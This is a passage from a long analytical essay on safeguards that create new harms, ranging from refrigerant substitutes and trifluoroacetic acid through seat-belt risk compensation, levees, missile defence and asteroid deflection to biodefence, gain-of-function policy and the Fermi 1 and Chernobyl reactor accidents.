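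The European Union had already moved faster on cars, with a 2006 directive that gradually banned refrigerants with a warming potential above 150 from new vehicles. Most manufacturers chose HFO-1234yf. HFOs have a double bond between two carbon atoms, so they break down in the air within days or weeks, before they can cause much warming. But nearly every molecule of HFO-1234yf turns into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), compared with at most about a fifth of HFC-134a molecules. Rain then washes the TFA into rivers, soil and groundwater.

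### Trifluoroacetic acid in 2026

The European Union counts TFA among the PFAS, or "forever chemicals", a large family of fluorine compounds that hardly break down. Scientists had long considered it less harmful than many other PFAS. ISPRA's *RAC-77* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the risk committee of the European Chemicals Agency unanimously recommended classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction, because of its effects on fetal development, and as very persistent and very mobile. The committee relied on animal studies. The recommendation is not yet law. A chemist consulted for Chemistry World's *Breakdown product of pesticides and refrigerants may be classed as reproductive toxicant* expected the European Commission to take 9 to 15 months over it.

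The European Food Safety Authority's *Consumer health-based guidance values for TFA* (2026) gives a safe single-day limit of 0.07 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For lifetime intake, the authority applied an additional safety factor of five, partly because nobody had done a long-term toxicity study. The lifetime limit for a 70-kilogram adult is therefore roughly one milligram a day. Two litres of tap water with one microgram of TFA per litre, a fairly typical level in Europe, contain about one five-hundredth of that amount. Food adds more, but current exposure from water is low.

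TFA levels may keep rising. Researchers at Lancaster University estimated that about 335,000 tonnes of TFA, mainly from refrigerants, settled on the Earth's surface between 2000 and 2022, according to Adevărul's *Substanță periculoasă descoperită în apa de la robinet*. Some pesticides also produce TFA, and conventional water treatment does not remove it.

A separate European proposal would restrict PFAS as a group, including HFO-1234yf. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026), the agency's risk committee favoured a full ban, but its socio-economic committee preferred exemptions for particular uses in the final opinion it adopted in November 2026. The Commission must now draft the rules, and member states will vote on them. Chemours (2026), which sells HFO refrigerants, supports the car industry's request for at least 13 more years for electric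 cars and 20 for other vehicles. It says the last change of refrigerant took more than 15 years, and that propane and carbon dioxide, the only alternatives being evaluated for cars, are not ready.

Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, is more optimistic about refrigerants in general and lists hydrocarbons, carbon dioxide, ammonia and air as alternatives already on sale. Ammonia is one of the toxic gases that CFCs replaced, and hydrocarbons such as propane are flammable. Engineers can manage these dangers much better than they could in the 1920s, partly because a modern household refrigerator needs less than 150 grams of gas.

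### Whether the replacements made things worse

The switch to CFCs supports the pessimists. CFCs threatened everyone, while the refrigerants they replaced poisoned people one household at a time. In a simulation that NASA scientists published in 2009, unrestricted growth in CFCs destroyed two-thirds of the ozone layer by 2065. The EPA estimates that the Montreal Protocol will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Without intervention, the previous section's ratio of new harm to old, *k*, would have been enormous. CFCs made refrigerators safe enough for ordinary kitchens, but that benefit would not come close to justifying the loss of the ozone layer.

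The later replacements did less harm than the chemicals they replaced. A kilogram of HFC-134a causes about 13 percent as much warming as a kilogram of CFC-12 and no ozone loss, and HFO-1234yf causes almost no warming at all. Phasing out CFCs also had a large climate benefit, because they are such strong greenhouse gases. The Montreal Protocol's 2010 assessment estimated that the treaty was by then preventing emissions equivalent to about 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. This was about five times the annual target for the first period of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

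People also recognised the problems with the replacements sooner. CFCs had been on sale for more than 40 years before Molina and Rowland's warning. When manufacturers adopted HFCs around 1990, scientists already knew that these chemicals would warm the climate, and by the mid-1990s scientists were studying TFA from refrigerants, long before HFO-1234yf reached the market. Governments and companies therefore foresaw the side effects of HFCs and HFOs, but accepted them because ozone loss and then warming seemed more urgent.

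Some of those side effects might have been avoidable. In 1993 a company in eastern Germany, working with Greenpeace, began selling a refrigerator that ran on propane and isobutane. Hydrocarbon refrigerators soon became standard in much of Europe, while the United States did not approve isobutane for household refrigerators until 2011. This fits Hansen and colleagues' finding that safer alternatives often existed when regulators made their choice. Hydrocarbons would have been harder to use in large air conditioners, which need much more gas.

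The evidence on TFA is incomplete, so nobody can yet calculate *k* for the move from HFCs to HFOs. *k* is probably far below 1 at present TFA levels. But no known natural process removes TFA at a useful rate, whereas CFC-12 disappears from the atmosphere over a century or so. If TFA proves more harmful than it looks, stopping production will not lower its level.

### What would have revealed the problem earlier

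Midgley's team checked whether CFC-12 was poisonous or flammable, which were the dangers of the gases it replaced. They do not seem to have asked where the gas would go after it leaked. Someone could have answered that question years earlier than anyone did, because in 1957 the British scientist James Lovelock invented a detector sensitive enough to find traces of CFCs in the air. When he took one on a voyage to the Antarctic in 1971, he found so much CFC-11 that nearly all of it ever made must still have been in the atmosphere, but he saw no conceivable hazard in it. Chemists had known since the 1930s that chlorine destroys ozone in the laboratory, but nobody connected this to the CFCs in the atmosphere until Molina and Rowland did in 1974.

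Chemists could predict the warming from HFCs by measuring in the laboratory how much infrared light the gases absorb and estimating how long they last in the air. The equivalent test for HFOs was to find out what they break down into and how long the products last. Neither test requires foreseeing every effect of a technology. Persistence alone does not prove that a substance is harmful, but it makes mistakes hard to undo, so it is worth looking more closely at a persistent substance before selling millions of tonnes of it.

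### Why institutions miss side effects

Regulators are usually responsible for one problem. The negotiators in Montreal wanted to protect the ozone layer, and HFCs don't damage it. The European officials who wrote the 2006 rule for cars judged refrigerants by how much they warm the climate, and HFO-1234yf did very well on that measure. Neither group's criteria included TFA. *Overlap is not duplication*, published by the European Environmental Bureau, a campaign group, cites a study the group helped commission, which found that gaps between European climate and chemicals law still allow the use of up to 40,000 tonnes of PFAS gases a year. The group wants stricter rules, but responsibility is in fact divided between the two areas of law.

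Wiener found the same weakness in hospitals. The Harvard study of New York hospital records attributed 72 percent of injuries from treatment to something other than a doctor's error. Wiener thought the most important cause was that departments failed to share information, so one specialist might prescribe a drug without knowing about an allergy another had recorded. He still saw benefits in specialising, because somebody who concentrates on one danger can study it in more depth and at lower cost. Esty puts more of the blame on Congress, whose committees write narrow laws and compete for attention.

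Another reason is that the victims are often absent when officials decide. Graham and Wiener call this the "omitted voice" problem, and it is worst for transfers and transformations, because the new harm falls on people other than those the fix protects. A well-organised neighbourhood can keep out a waste incinerator, which then goes to a place with less influence. Many of the people whom CFCs would have harmed were not yet born. A huge number of people will drink water containing TFA, but each has only a small stake in the rules for car air conditioners, while manufacturers have a large one.

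Looking for side effects also costs money and delays protection against the target risk. The European proposal covers an estimated 10,000 PFAS. *EU-Behörde schlägt neue Regeln für Ewigkeitschemikalien vor* (finanzen.at, 2026) reports that the EU's auditors complained that most are unregistered, so regulators know little about their dangers. Wiener advises minimising the combined cost of investigations and missed harms. Suppose a study costs $1 million and has a 5 percent chance of revealing an avoidable $100 million harm. The study's expected benefit is $5 million, so society should pay for it. But an agency has little reason to commission the study if the $1 million must come from its own budget and it gets no credit for preventing harm in another agency's field.

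Wiener would therefore appoint officials to oversee the specialists and watch the overall result, as a family doctor does for a patient with several illnesses. Esty found Graham and Wiener's proposals too timid and preferred the judge Stephen Breyer's idea of a small central group of experts with authority over several agencies. Either arrangement could have helped with HFOs, since the facts about TFA were available and someone only had to bring them together. Neither would have helped much with CFCs in 1930, because nobody yet had the measurements.

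## Safeguards that change behaviour or create new weapons

The side effects of refrigerants came from chemistry, and laboratories could measure most of them. Other safeguards do harm because of how people react to them. A driver who feels safer may drive faster, and a government whose rival builds a missile shield may build more missiles. Some defences can also be used as weapons, and the harm then depends on who gets hold of them.

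### Drivers who feel safe

When people who feel protected take more risks, economists and psychologists call it risk compensation. The net effect of the safeguard is then its direct protection minus the harm from the added exposure. Suppose that a seat belt cuts a driver's chance of dying in a crash by a fraction *p*, and that drivers who wear one crash more often by a fraction *e*. Deaths among drivers then fall by

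*p* − *e*(1 − *p*)

The extra crashes count at the lower rate of 1 − *p* because the belt also protects drivers in those crashes. Laboratory evidence puts *p* at 40 to 50 percent for people in front seats. The table is based on a value of 45 percent and the assumption that deaths among pedestrians, who have no belt, rise in proportion to crashes.

| Extra crashes | Drivers' deaths | Pedestrians' deaths |
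|---|---|---|
| None | Down 45% | No change |
| 10% | Down 40% | Up 10% |
| 40% | Down 23% | Up 40% |
| 82% | No change | Up 82% |

Drivers would have to crash 82 percent more often to lose the whole benefit. But if they drive even slightly less carefully, they transfer some of their risk to pedestrians.

In 1975 the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman claimed that American drivers had completely offset the benefit of car safety rules. The rules, which dated from 1966, required seat belts and other equipment in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the equipment. Peltzman compared the actual number of deaths with a statistical estimate of the number without the rules, and found no reduction. The rules seemed to have saved some people inside cars but to have caused more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

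Later studies mostly contradicted Peltzman's findings. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes and linked the federal standards to far fewer occupant deaths. Vehicles that met the standards also killed somewhat fewer pedestrians, the opposite of what Peltzman's theory predicts. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some compensating behaviour by drivers, but the engineering benefit was much larger.

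The best-known study is Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003). They followed all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, while every state except New Hampshire passed a seat belt law. To test whether drivers compensate for wearing belts by driving less carefully, they mainly looked at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Belts cannot protect these people, so belt use can affect them only by changing how others drive.

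Simply comparing belt use with road deaths is misleading, because people are more likely to wear belts where the roads are dangerous. Cohen and Einav showed that such a comparison makes belts appear to kill people both inside and outside cars, and they thought this explained some of the earlier support for Peltzman. They therefore used only the changes in belt use caused by belt laws, which states passed at different times, mostly for political reasons unrelated to road deaths. A law raised belt use by about 22 percentage points if the police could stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 if they needed another reason to stop them.

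Each additional percentage point of seat belt use saved about 136 lives a year. Raising use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the government's estimate of 5,536. Cohen and Einav found no significant effect on deaths outside cars, though there may still be one. In their analysis that gives 3,000 lives saved, the margin of error allows up to about 1,200 more deaths outside cars, which would still leave a large net benefit. The estimate for occupants already counts any of their deaths caused by careless driving. Careless driving is therefore very unlikely to offset all the lives saved by belts.

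In one version of the analysis, however, deaths outside cars rose by about 8 percent in states that adopted the stricter kind of law, and Cohen and Einav could not explain why. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the study with data up to 2019. They found that the stricter laws reduced deaths among occupants by 5 to 9 percent. Most versions of their analysis again showed no effect on deaths among other people, but a few showed an increase, so some drivers may compensate a little.

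The evidence is less reassuring for antilock brakes. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State, including about 270 who switched to a car with airbags and about as many who switched to one with antilock brakes. They found that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers had used the extra safety to travel faster. However, they had no speed data and noted that some drivers may not use antilock brakes properly. The finding on airbags is weaker still, because only 16 accidents in the original sample caused an evident injury or worse, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

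Drivers can feel better brakes working every time they stop, but they don't notice a seat belt's effect until a crash, which may be why compensation is easier to find for brakes. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his 1975 paper "a primitive piece of work" but stands by the theory. He says the disagreement is over how large the response is in each case. For seat belts, the response seems small, and the ratio of new harm to old, *k*, is very probably below 1.

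### Levees that attract building

Levees can have a similar effect on where people live. They keep out ordinary floods, so people build on the land behind them, and a flood that gets through destroys more. Suppose a flood plain with $100 million of property floods in 4 percent of years, and each flood destroys everything. The expected damage is $4 million a year. A levee that lowers the yearly chance of a flood to 1 percent reduces this to $1 million. But if people keep building until the property is worth $500 million, the expected damage rises to $5 million a year, more than before the levee.

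The levee could still have been worth building, because people have been able to use the land. The extra damage is a pure loss only if people could have built just as well on higher ground.

The American geographer Gilbert White wrote in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945) that floods are acts of God, but flood losses are "largely acts of man". According to Resources' *The rush to build below the flood marks*, a group he later led at the University of Chicago found that average annual flood losses had kept rising in the two decades after 1936, although the United States had spent $4 billion on flood protection. The country was also becoming richer and more populous, so losses would probably have risen somewhat anyway.

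Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, measured the effect by comparing a national database of levees with decades of land-cover maps. After a levee was built, urban growth behind it accelerated by 62 percent, compared with 29 percent in the county as a whole. Part of the difference may arise because officials put levees where they already expect a town to grow. The researchers acknowledge in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* that they measured development rather than the resulting flood risk.

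A levee can leave some people worse off even without new building. According to UC Davis, a study of the Sny levee system, which protects farmland beside the Mississippi in Illinois, found that it prevents about $51 million of damage a year. Yet up to a third of the homes behind it faced a higher risk of flood damage than they would have without it, because a levee releases water violently when it breaks. Households also buy about 20 percent less flood insurance after a levee goes up, so fewer can afford to rebuild after a flood.

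A levee works better with a rule about what people may build behind it. Ding and colleagues found that the levee effect weakened and then reversed from the late 1970s, and they credit laws that restrict building on flood plains. Since 1968, American towns have had to adopt such restrictions for their residents to get federal flood insurance. Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) reports that developers have built 844,000 homes on flood plains since the turn of the century, fewer than if they had chosen sites at random.

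### Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

Drivers and householders respond to a safeguard mainly for their own convenience, but a rival may try to defeat it. Nuclear powers deter each other by making sure they could still retaliate after a surprise attack. A country that wants 100 warheads to reach its enemy's territory needs 200 if the enemy's interceptors stop half, and 1,000 if they stop nine-tenths.

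Missile defences look most threatening when combined with a first strike. Interceptors that could never stop a full attack might stop the few missiles that survived a surprise attack, so a government that builds them to protect its cities can appear to be preparing to strike first. Its rival has to plan years ahead, before anyone knows how well the interceptors work, and will probably assume that they work well. Even a defence that fails can therefore lead the rival to build more missiles, which leaves both sides worse off than if nobody had built the defence.

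Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, warned in 1967 that if the United States built a heavy missile defence, the Soviet Union would add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out. The Americans were already reacting in the same way to the defences around Moscow. They began putting several warheads on each missile partly to overwhelm Soviet interceptors, and an extra warhead generally cost less than the interceptors needed to stop it.

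In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors per site. They cut this to one site each in 1974. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, and the United States defended a missile field in North Dakota for a few months before closing the site. The two countries deliberately left nearly everyone in both undefended because, according to the treaty's preamble, limits on defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons. The treaty was an upstream measure because it removed one incentive to build more missiles.

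The success of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is hard to judge because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The American and Soviet arsenals continued to grow into the 1980s, largely because the treaty did not stop either side from adding warheads to its missiles, though supporters can argue that they would have grown even faster otherwise. The United States withdrew in 2002 so that it could defend itself against countries such as North Korea, and deployed 44 long-range interceptors. American and Russian arsenals nevertheless kept shrinking for years afterwards. Such a small defence could not stop a Russian attack, so Russia had little need to respond by building more warheads.

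Russia did respond in other ways. In 2018 President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a glider that can manoeuvre around defences, and said they were an answer to the American withdrawal. He may have wanted some of them anyway. In 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger defence, now called Golden Dome, with interceptors in space. Russia and China jointly condemned the plan as destabilising. The theory predicts a stronger reaction to this system than to the 44 interceptors, because it aims to stop attacks by major powers as well as small ones.

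### Steering asteroids

A system for deflecting asteroids might itself be a weapon. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan and the radar specialist Steven Ostro argued that anyone who could steer an asteroid away from Earth could also steer a harmless one towards it. At the time, some American weapons scientists were proposing to prepare nuclear explosives against asteroids.

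Sagan and Ostro began with the natural danger. An asteroid about 1.5 kilometres across would throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide and probably kill more than a billion people. Such impacts happen every few hundred thousand years, so Sagan and Ostro put the odds against one in the next century at about 5,000 to 1. Spread over the roughly 500,000 years between impacts, 1.5 billion deaths average 3,000 a year, while smoking was then killing about 3 million people a year. They accepted that the end of civilisation is a different kind of loss from the same number of scattered deaths. But they thought anyone who prioritised asteroids for that reason should first compare them with other unlikely catastrophes, such as new pandemics.

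To deflect a large asteroid, engineers would set off a series of nuclear explosions near its surface, checking its orbit after each one. Anyone who wanted to misuse this method to hit Earth would need an asteroid that was already going to pass close by. When Sagan and Ostro wrote, astronomers knew of about 100 near-Earth asteroids up to a kilometre across, and only about one per century would come close enough. The best candidate, 1991 OA, could be diverted in 2070 with explosives totalling about 60 megatons. But Sagan and Ostro estimated that there were about 2,000 such objects, so with a full catalogue, a suitable one would turn up every few years.

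They did not estimate the probability of misuse, but called it "unknown but probably much higher" than that of a natural impact. They pointed to Hitler, who in 1945 ordered the destruction of what Germans needed to survive, and doubted that nuclear retaliation would have deterred him. They also worried about fanatics and careless technicians. They thought international control was unrealistic, and an attacker might be able to hide the explosions behind the asteroid.

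An estimated 1 in 5,000 chance of a natural impact per century is about 1 in 500,000 per year. Even if a deflection system prevented every natural impact, it would do more harm than good if the annual chance of a deliberate or accidental impact of the same size exceeded 1 in 500,000.

Their case is stronger because astronomers would probably find a threatening asteroid decades before it arrived. That would leave time to build a deflection system, so waiting to build one adds almost no risk. Sagan and Ostro therefore supported a $300 million survey that would find more than 95 percent of the large asteroids within 30 years, but opposed building a deflection system in advance. Comets from the outer solar system are the main exception, because they may give only a few months' warning. They could account for up to a quarter of the serious danger, but Sagan and Ostro thought a defence against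 them was unaffordable and would add even less acceptable risks.

Sagan also told how the people of the Greek city of Camarina drained a marsh to improve public health. According to Skeptic's *An Uneasy Alliance Over*, the marsh had kept out their enemies, who then destroyed the city. The people of Camarina removed a defence rather than creating a weapon, so the story supports the general warning more than the case against deflection.

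Critics reply that asteroids make poor weapons. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that they are indiscriminate, work only once and are hard to hide, and that even people who want to kill nearly everyone have cheaper options. It adds that someone who can deflect an asteroid cannot necessarily aim one. Someone protecting Earth can make an asteroid miss by any distance in almost any direction, whereas an attacker has to hit a small moving target. Sagan and Ostro agreed that aiming is harder, but not by orders of magnitude. The critics are more convincing about ordinary military use. Their arguments are weaker for a madman with a space programme, but such a person would probably also have nuclear missiles and could use them much sooner.

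The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), thought a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely but possibly still a larger risk than a natural one. Both can be true because the natural risk is so low.

The risk of a large asteroid impact is also lower than it appeared in 1994. Astronomers have now found more than 95 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and none is on course to hit Earth in the next century. According to an article in Scientific American, once only 2 percent of the large objects remained undiscovered, one of those would hit Earth about once in five million years. Most of the protection so far has come from searching for asteroids, which is much harder to misuse than explosives. In 2022 NASA showed that it could alter the orbit of a small asteroid, about 160 metres across, by crashing a spacecraft into it. This method doesn't need nuclear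 weapons, but it wouldn't work on a very large asteroid discovered late.

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, examined the use of nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids in a 2019 paper. He described a tradeoff between asteroid risk and the risk of war, which he thought more important than the risk of an attack using an asteroid. Nuclear explosives would be necessary only for the largest and most imminent impacts, which are extremely rare. Keeping them for that purpose could give governments a reason to retain or develop nuclear weapons. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office reported that officials were keeping some warhead parts they would otherwise have dismantled, in case the parts were useful against an asteroid.

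Baum reached no firm conclusion about whether nuclear deflection would reduce risk overall, because he could not say whether its overall effect on war would be good or bad. More nuclear weapons could make nuclear war more likely, but they might also deter conventional wars. His conclusion is weaker than Sagan and Ostro's, but he was also asking a broader question.

### The anthrax letters

Misuse of asteroid defences is hypothetical, but misuse of biodefence (protection against germ weapons) has probably already happened. In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

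The FBI first investigated Steven Hatfill, a former Army scientist, who turned out to be innocent and won a settlement worth $5.8 million. It then concluded that Bruce Ivins had sent the letters alone. Ivins was a microbiologist who had worked for years on anthrax vaccines at the Army's main biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case.

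The FBI relied partly on genetic evidence, which it said traced the anthrax in the letters to a flask in Ivins's care. It asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the science. In 2011, a committee of the Academy's research council reported that the evidence was consistent with that origin, but that the science alone could not definitively establish where the anthrax came from. The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty, and the FBI also relied on other evidence, such as his unusual late hours in the laboratory.

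Whether Ivins was the attacker remains in doubt, but that matters less to the argument about biodefence, because the committee accepted that the letters contained a strain that laboratories had shared for defensive research. If the FBI is right about Ivins, both the attacker and the weapon came from a programme meant to protect Americans from germ weapons.

The government responded by expanding biodefence. Annual civilian spending rose from well under $1 billion before the attacks to several billion dollars. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the number of high-containment laboratories registered to work with the most dangerous agents had grown from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. No federal agency was responsible for deciding how many the country needed or assessing their combined risk.

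More biodefence laboratories mean more people with access to dangerous germs. If, for illustration, 10,000 people have access and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of carrying out an attack, the total chance is about 1 percent a year. That total rises with the number of people, however carefully each one is vetted. Foreign governments may also suspect that secret defensive work is a cover for weapons. The 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons allows research for protection, which outsiders often cannot tell apart from weapons work.

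The money also bought protection, including enough smallpox vaccine for every American. Some of it had other benefits. The US military's research agency began funding Moderna's work on RNA medicines in 2013, seven years before the company made a Covid-19 vaccine. That vaccine saved far more people than the five who died, although the military might have funded the work even without the expansion. Vaccine research and stockpiles also need fewer people handling dangerous germs than the United States now allows.

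### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

One of the sharpest disputes in biodefence is over experiments that make a germ more contagious or deadly in order to learn how to stop it. People often call this "gain-of-function" research, though that term also covers much harmless work. The dispute became public in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin modified bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board first asked them to withhold the details, then changed its mind, and both studies appeared in 2012.

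Supporters of experiments that modify viruses say the results show which natural viruses are closest to causing a pandemic, so that health agencies can watch for them and prepare vaccines. Critics answer that surveillance rarely works that way, because a change that is dangerous in one strain may not be dangerous in another. They also fear that a modified virus could escape or that someone could copy the published method. Safer experiments can answer many of the same questions, though not always as convincingly. Some protections, such as cleaner indoor air, carry almost no risk of misuse, which is one reason to develop defensive technologies first.

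The two sides disagree enormously about the size of the risk. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, two public health researchers, estimated that a laboratory working on highly contagious and deadly flu had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a pandemic. They thought such a pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Multiplying these figures gives an expected toll of 200 deaths to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory for each year of work. Fouchier replied that they had ignored the special precautions in laboratories like his, and put the risk many orders of magnitude lower.

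Neither estimate is reliable, because both combine data on ordinary laboratory infections with guesses about a virus that has never infected a person. But if an escape could kill millions, even a small chance of one outweighs a modest benefit. Supporters have struggled to name a vaccine or a public health decision that depended on these experiments. The case against publishing methods that an attacker could use is stronger, because nobody can withdraw them later.

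The American government stopped funding new experiments of this kind on flu and two coronaviruses in 2014, and allowed funding again in 2017 after adding a special review. Covid-19 made the argument over these experiments more bitter because some people suspect it came from a laboratory, although nobody has proved where it began. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy, due to take effect in May 2025.

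The current policy is set by an executive order that President Trump signed the day before that date. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the United States until a new policy was ready, and ended federal funding for such research in countries such as China and Iran. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years. The White House science office had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but missed the deadline in September 2025.

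Officials must define dangerous research broadly enough to stop the most dangerous experiments without also stopping work on diseases that already kill people. By August 2025 the National Institutes of Health had suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis, and many scientists objected that these posed no pandemic risk. The funding rules also do not cover private laboratories that take no federal money. The order directed officials to draw up a plan for those laboratories, and to propose legislation where the government lacks the power to act.

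## Safeguards that cause accidents or cannot safely be stopped

Levees and missile shields cause harm through how people respond to them. Other safeguards can cause an accident directly, because the protective part breaks or does something its designers overlooked. Others work well while they run, but people come to depend on them and cannot safely switch them off.

### The safety plates at Fermi 1

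Adding a safety part to a machine also adds a new way for the machine to fail, because the part can come loose, jam or catch fire. By contrast, a smoke alarm with a flat battery does not make a house more likely to burn.

The first reactor at the Enrico Fermi plant in Michigan was cooled by liquid sodium. According to the nuclear engineer Dave Lochbaum (2016) in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, someone worried late in the design that molten fuel from a meltdown would collect at the bottom of the vessel, where enough uranium and plutonium in one place could restart the chain reaction. So the designers added six pie-shaped metal guides to spread the fuel out, and covered each with a thin liner of zirconium, which has a high melting point.

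In 1966 two of the liners came loose. The flowing sodium pushed them up against the underside of the core, where they blocked the flow of coolant. The engineer Nick Touran (2022) puts the blockage at 97 percent. In June the sodium leaving one fuel element was 20 to 25 percent hotter than the rest, and in August it was 40 to 47 percent hotter. Workers suspected faulty thermometers, so they moved some of the fuel to check and restarted the reactor in October. On 5 October radiation alarms went off and the operators shut the reactor down. Two fuel elements had partly melted.

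According to *Fermi*, an account by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, there was no abnormal release of radiation, but the reactor did not restart for three years and nine months. By then workers had removed the guides because they decided the guides served no useful safety purpose.

Lochbaum thinks the designers could have prevented the accident by asking what would happen if a liner broke loose. This is easier to see in hindsight, since a reactor has thousands of parts that might break. But the liners sat in the path of the coolant and could cause a meltdown whenever the reactor was running, even though they could help only after one had happened. A safeguard against a very rare event has to be extremely reliable if its own failure can start an accident during normal operation.

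### The shutdown system at Chernobyl

At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, the emergency shutdown system briefly strengthened the chain reaction it was supposed to stop. The accident also began with a test of a safety measure. If the plant lost outside power, its diesel generators would need up to a minute to start driving the cooling pumps. Engineers wanted to know whether the turbine, still spinning, could power the pumps until then.

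The fullest international account is the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers revised their earlier report. The main events were these:

1. On 25 April 1986 the operators reduced the reactor to half power and held it there for about 11 hours.
2. Soon after midnight the power fell to about 1 percent of normal. To raise it again, the operators pulled out most of the control rods, which slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons.
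3. They ran all eight cooling pumps, and the water entering the core was close to boiling. In this type of reactor steam bubbles could speed up the reaction, because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water does.
4. At 1:23 a.m. they cut off the turbine. The four pumps it was powering slowed down, and more of the water boiled.
5. At 1:23:40, in a timeline published by Nuclear Engineering International, an operator pressed the emergency button to send the rods back into the core. Three seconds later, alarms showed the power rising dangerously fast.

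The reactor exploded within seconds. About 30 workers and firefighters died in the following months, and the radiation caused many more illnesses, mainly thyroid cancers.

The shutdown system's fault was in its rods. A section of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod to keep water out of the channel when the rod was raised. With the rod fully raised, 1.25 metres of water remained beneath the graphite. When the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out, and because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction in the lower core grew stronger before the absorbing section arrived. Full insertion took 18 seconds, which was far too slow.

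Engineers had discovered this effect in 1983 at a similar plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants and said he would change the design, but never did. He also recommended new operating procedures, which the plants did not adopt. According to the IAEA report, many people apparently believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise.

It is still uncertain how much the rods contributed. The advisers thought that the shutdown "may well have been the decisive contributory factor", but a pump failure or a burst fuel channel could have set off much the same accident. The reactor was already unstable because steam tended to speed up the reaction. The shutdown system was clearly least reliable in the kind of emergency it was meant for. Engineers later redesigned the rods, so the lesson is to keep safeguards but test them in abnormal conditions and act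 on the results.

### Why safety devices add complexity

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He blamed complexity, which allows small failures to combine in ways nobody expected, and tight coupling, which means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in.

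Perrow counted safety devices among the parts that can interact. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and adding a safety device as an eleventh part creates ten more. Most of these pairs will never interact, but designers cannot examine every combination of failures in a large plant. An alarm or backup can also confuse the operators. At the Fermi 1 reactor, a part installed in case of a meltdown interfered with the cooling, and the problem then went unnoticed because the thermometers were misread.

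Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power. His theory explains why accidents surprise people, but it does not predict how often they will happen, which matters most in deciding whether to keep a technology. Modern airliners are far more complex than those of the 1950s and also far safer. Engineers can also improve safety without adding parts, by using less of a dangerous material or simplifying the controls.

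### When backups help

Redundancy means giving a system more components than it needs, so that one can take over from another. The standard argument for it is arithmetic. In an example from the University of Maryland, a spacecraft has three computers, each with a 5 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000.

The calculation is wrong if one event can disable all three. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, shows that no number of backups can bring the risk below the chance of such an event. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a power surge that destroys every computer. The total risk is about 6 percent with one computer, 1.2 percent with two, and 1.0 percent with three. A fourth would barely reduce the risk, so the money would be better spent on surge protection.

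A single cause that can disable several backups at once is easy to overlook. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner exploded over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, any one of which was supposed to be enough to control the aircraft. The manufacturer had considered a triple failure practically impossible.

Backups can also make people overconfident. Each joint in the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather might stop the first seal from working. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, writes that the contractor's managers had supported a delay but changed their minds when an official reminded them of the second seal (reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*). The cold had stiffened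 both seals, and seven astronauts died.

### More guards and less security

Sagan's account of Challenger comes from *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which is mainly about guards. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear plants. Sagan gave three reasons this might reduce security: a guard may be working for the enemy, guards may relax because they expect their colleagues to act, and managers who feel safer may take more risks.

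The table gives an example of the first of these, in which each guard has a 75 percent chance of stopping an intruder, independently of the others, and a 1 percent chance of being a traitor. In the third column, one traitor can let the attackers in, while in the fourth it takes two.

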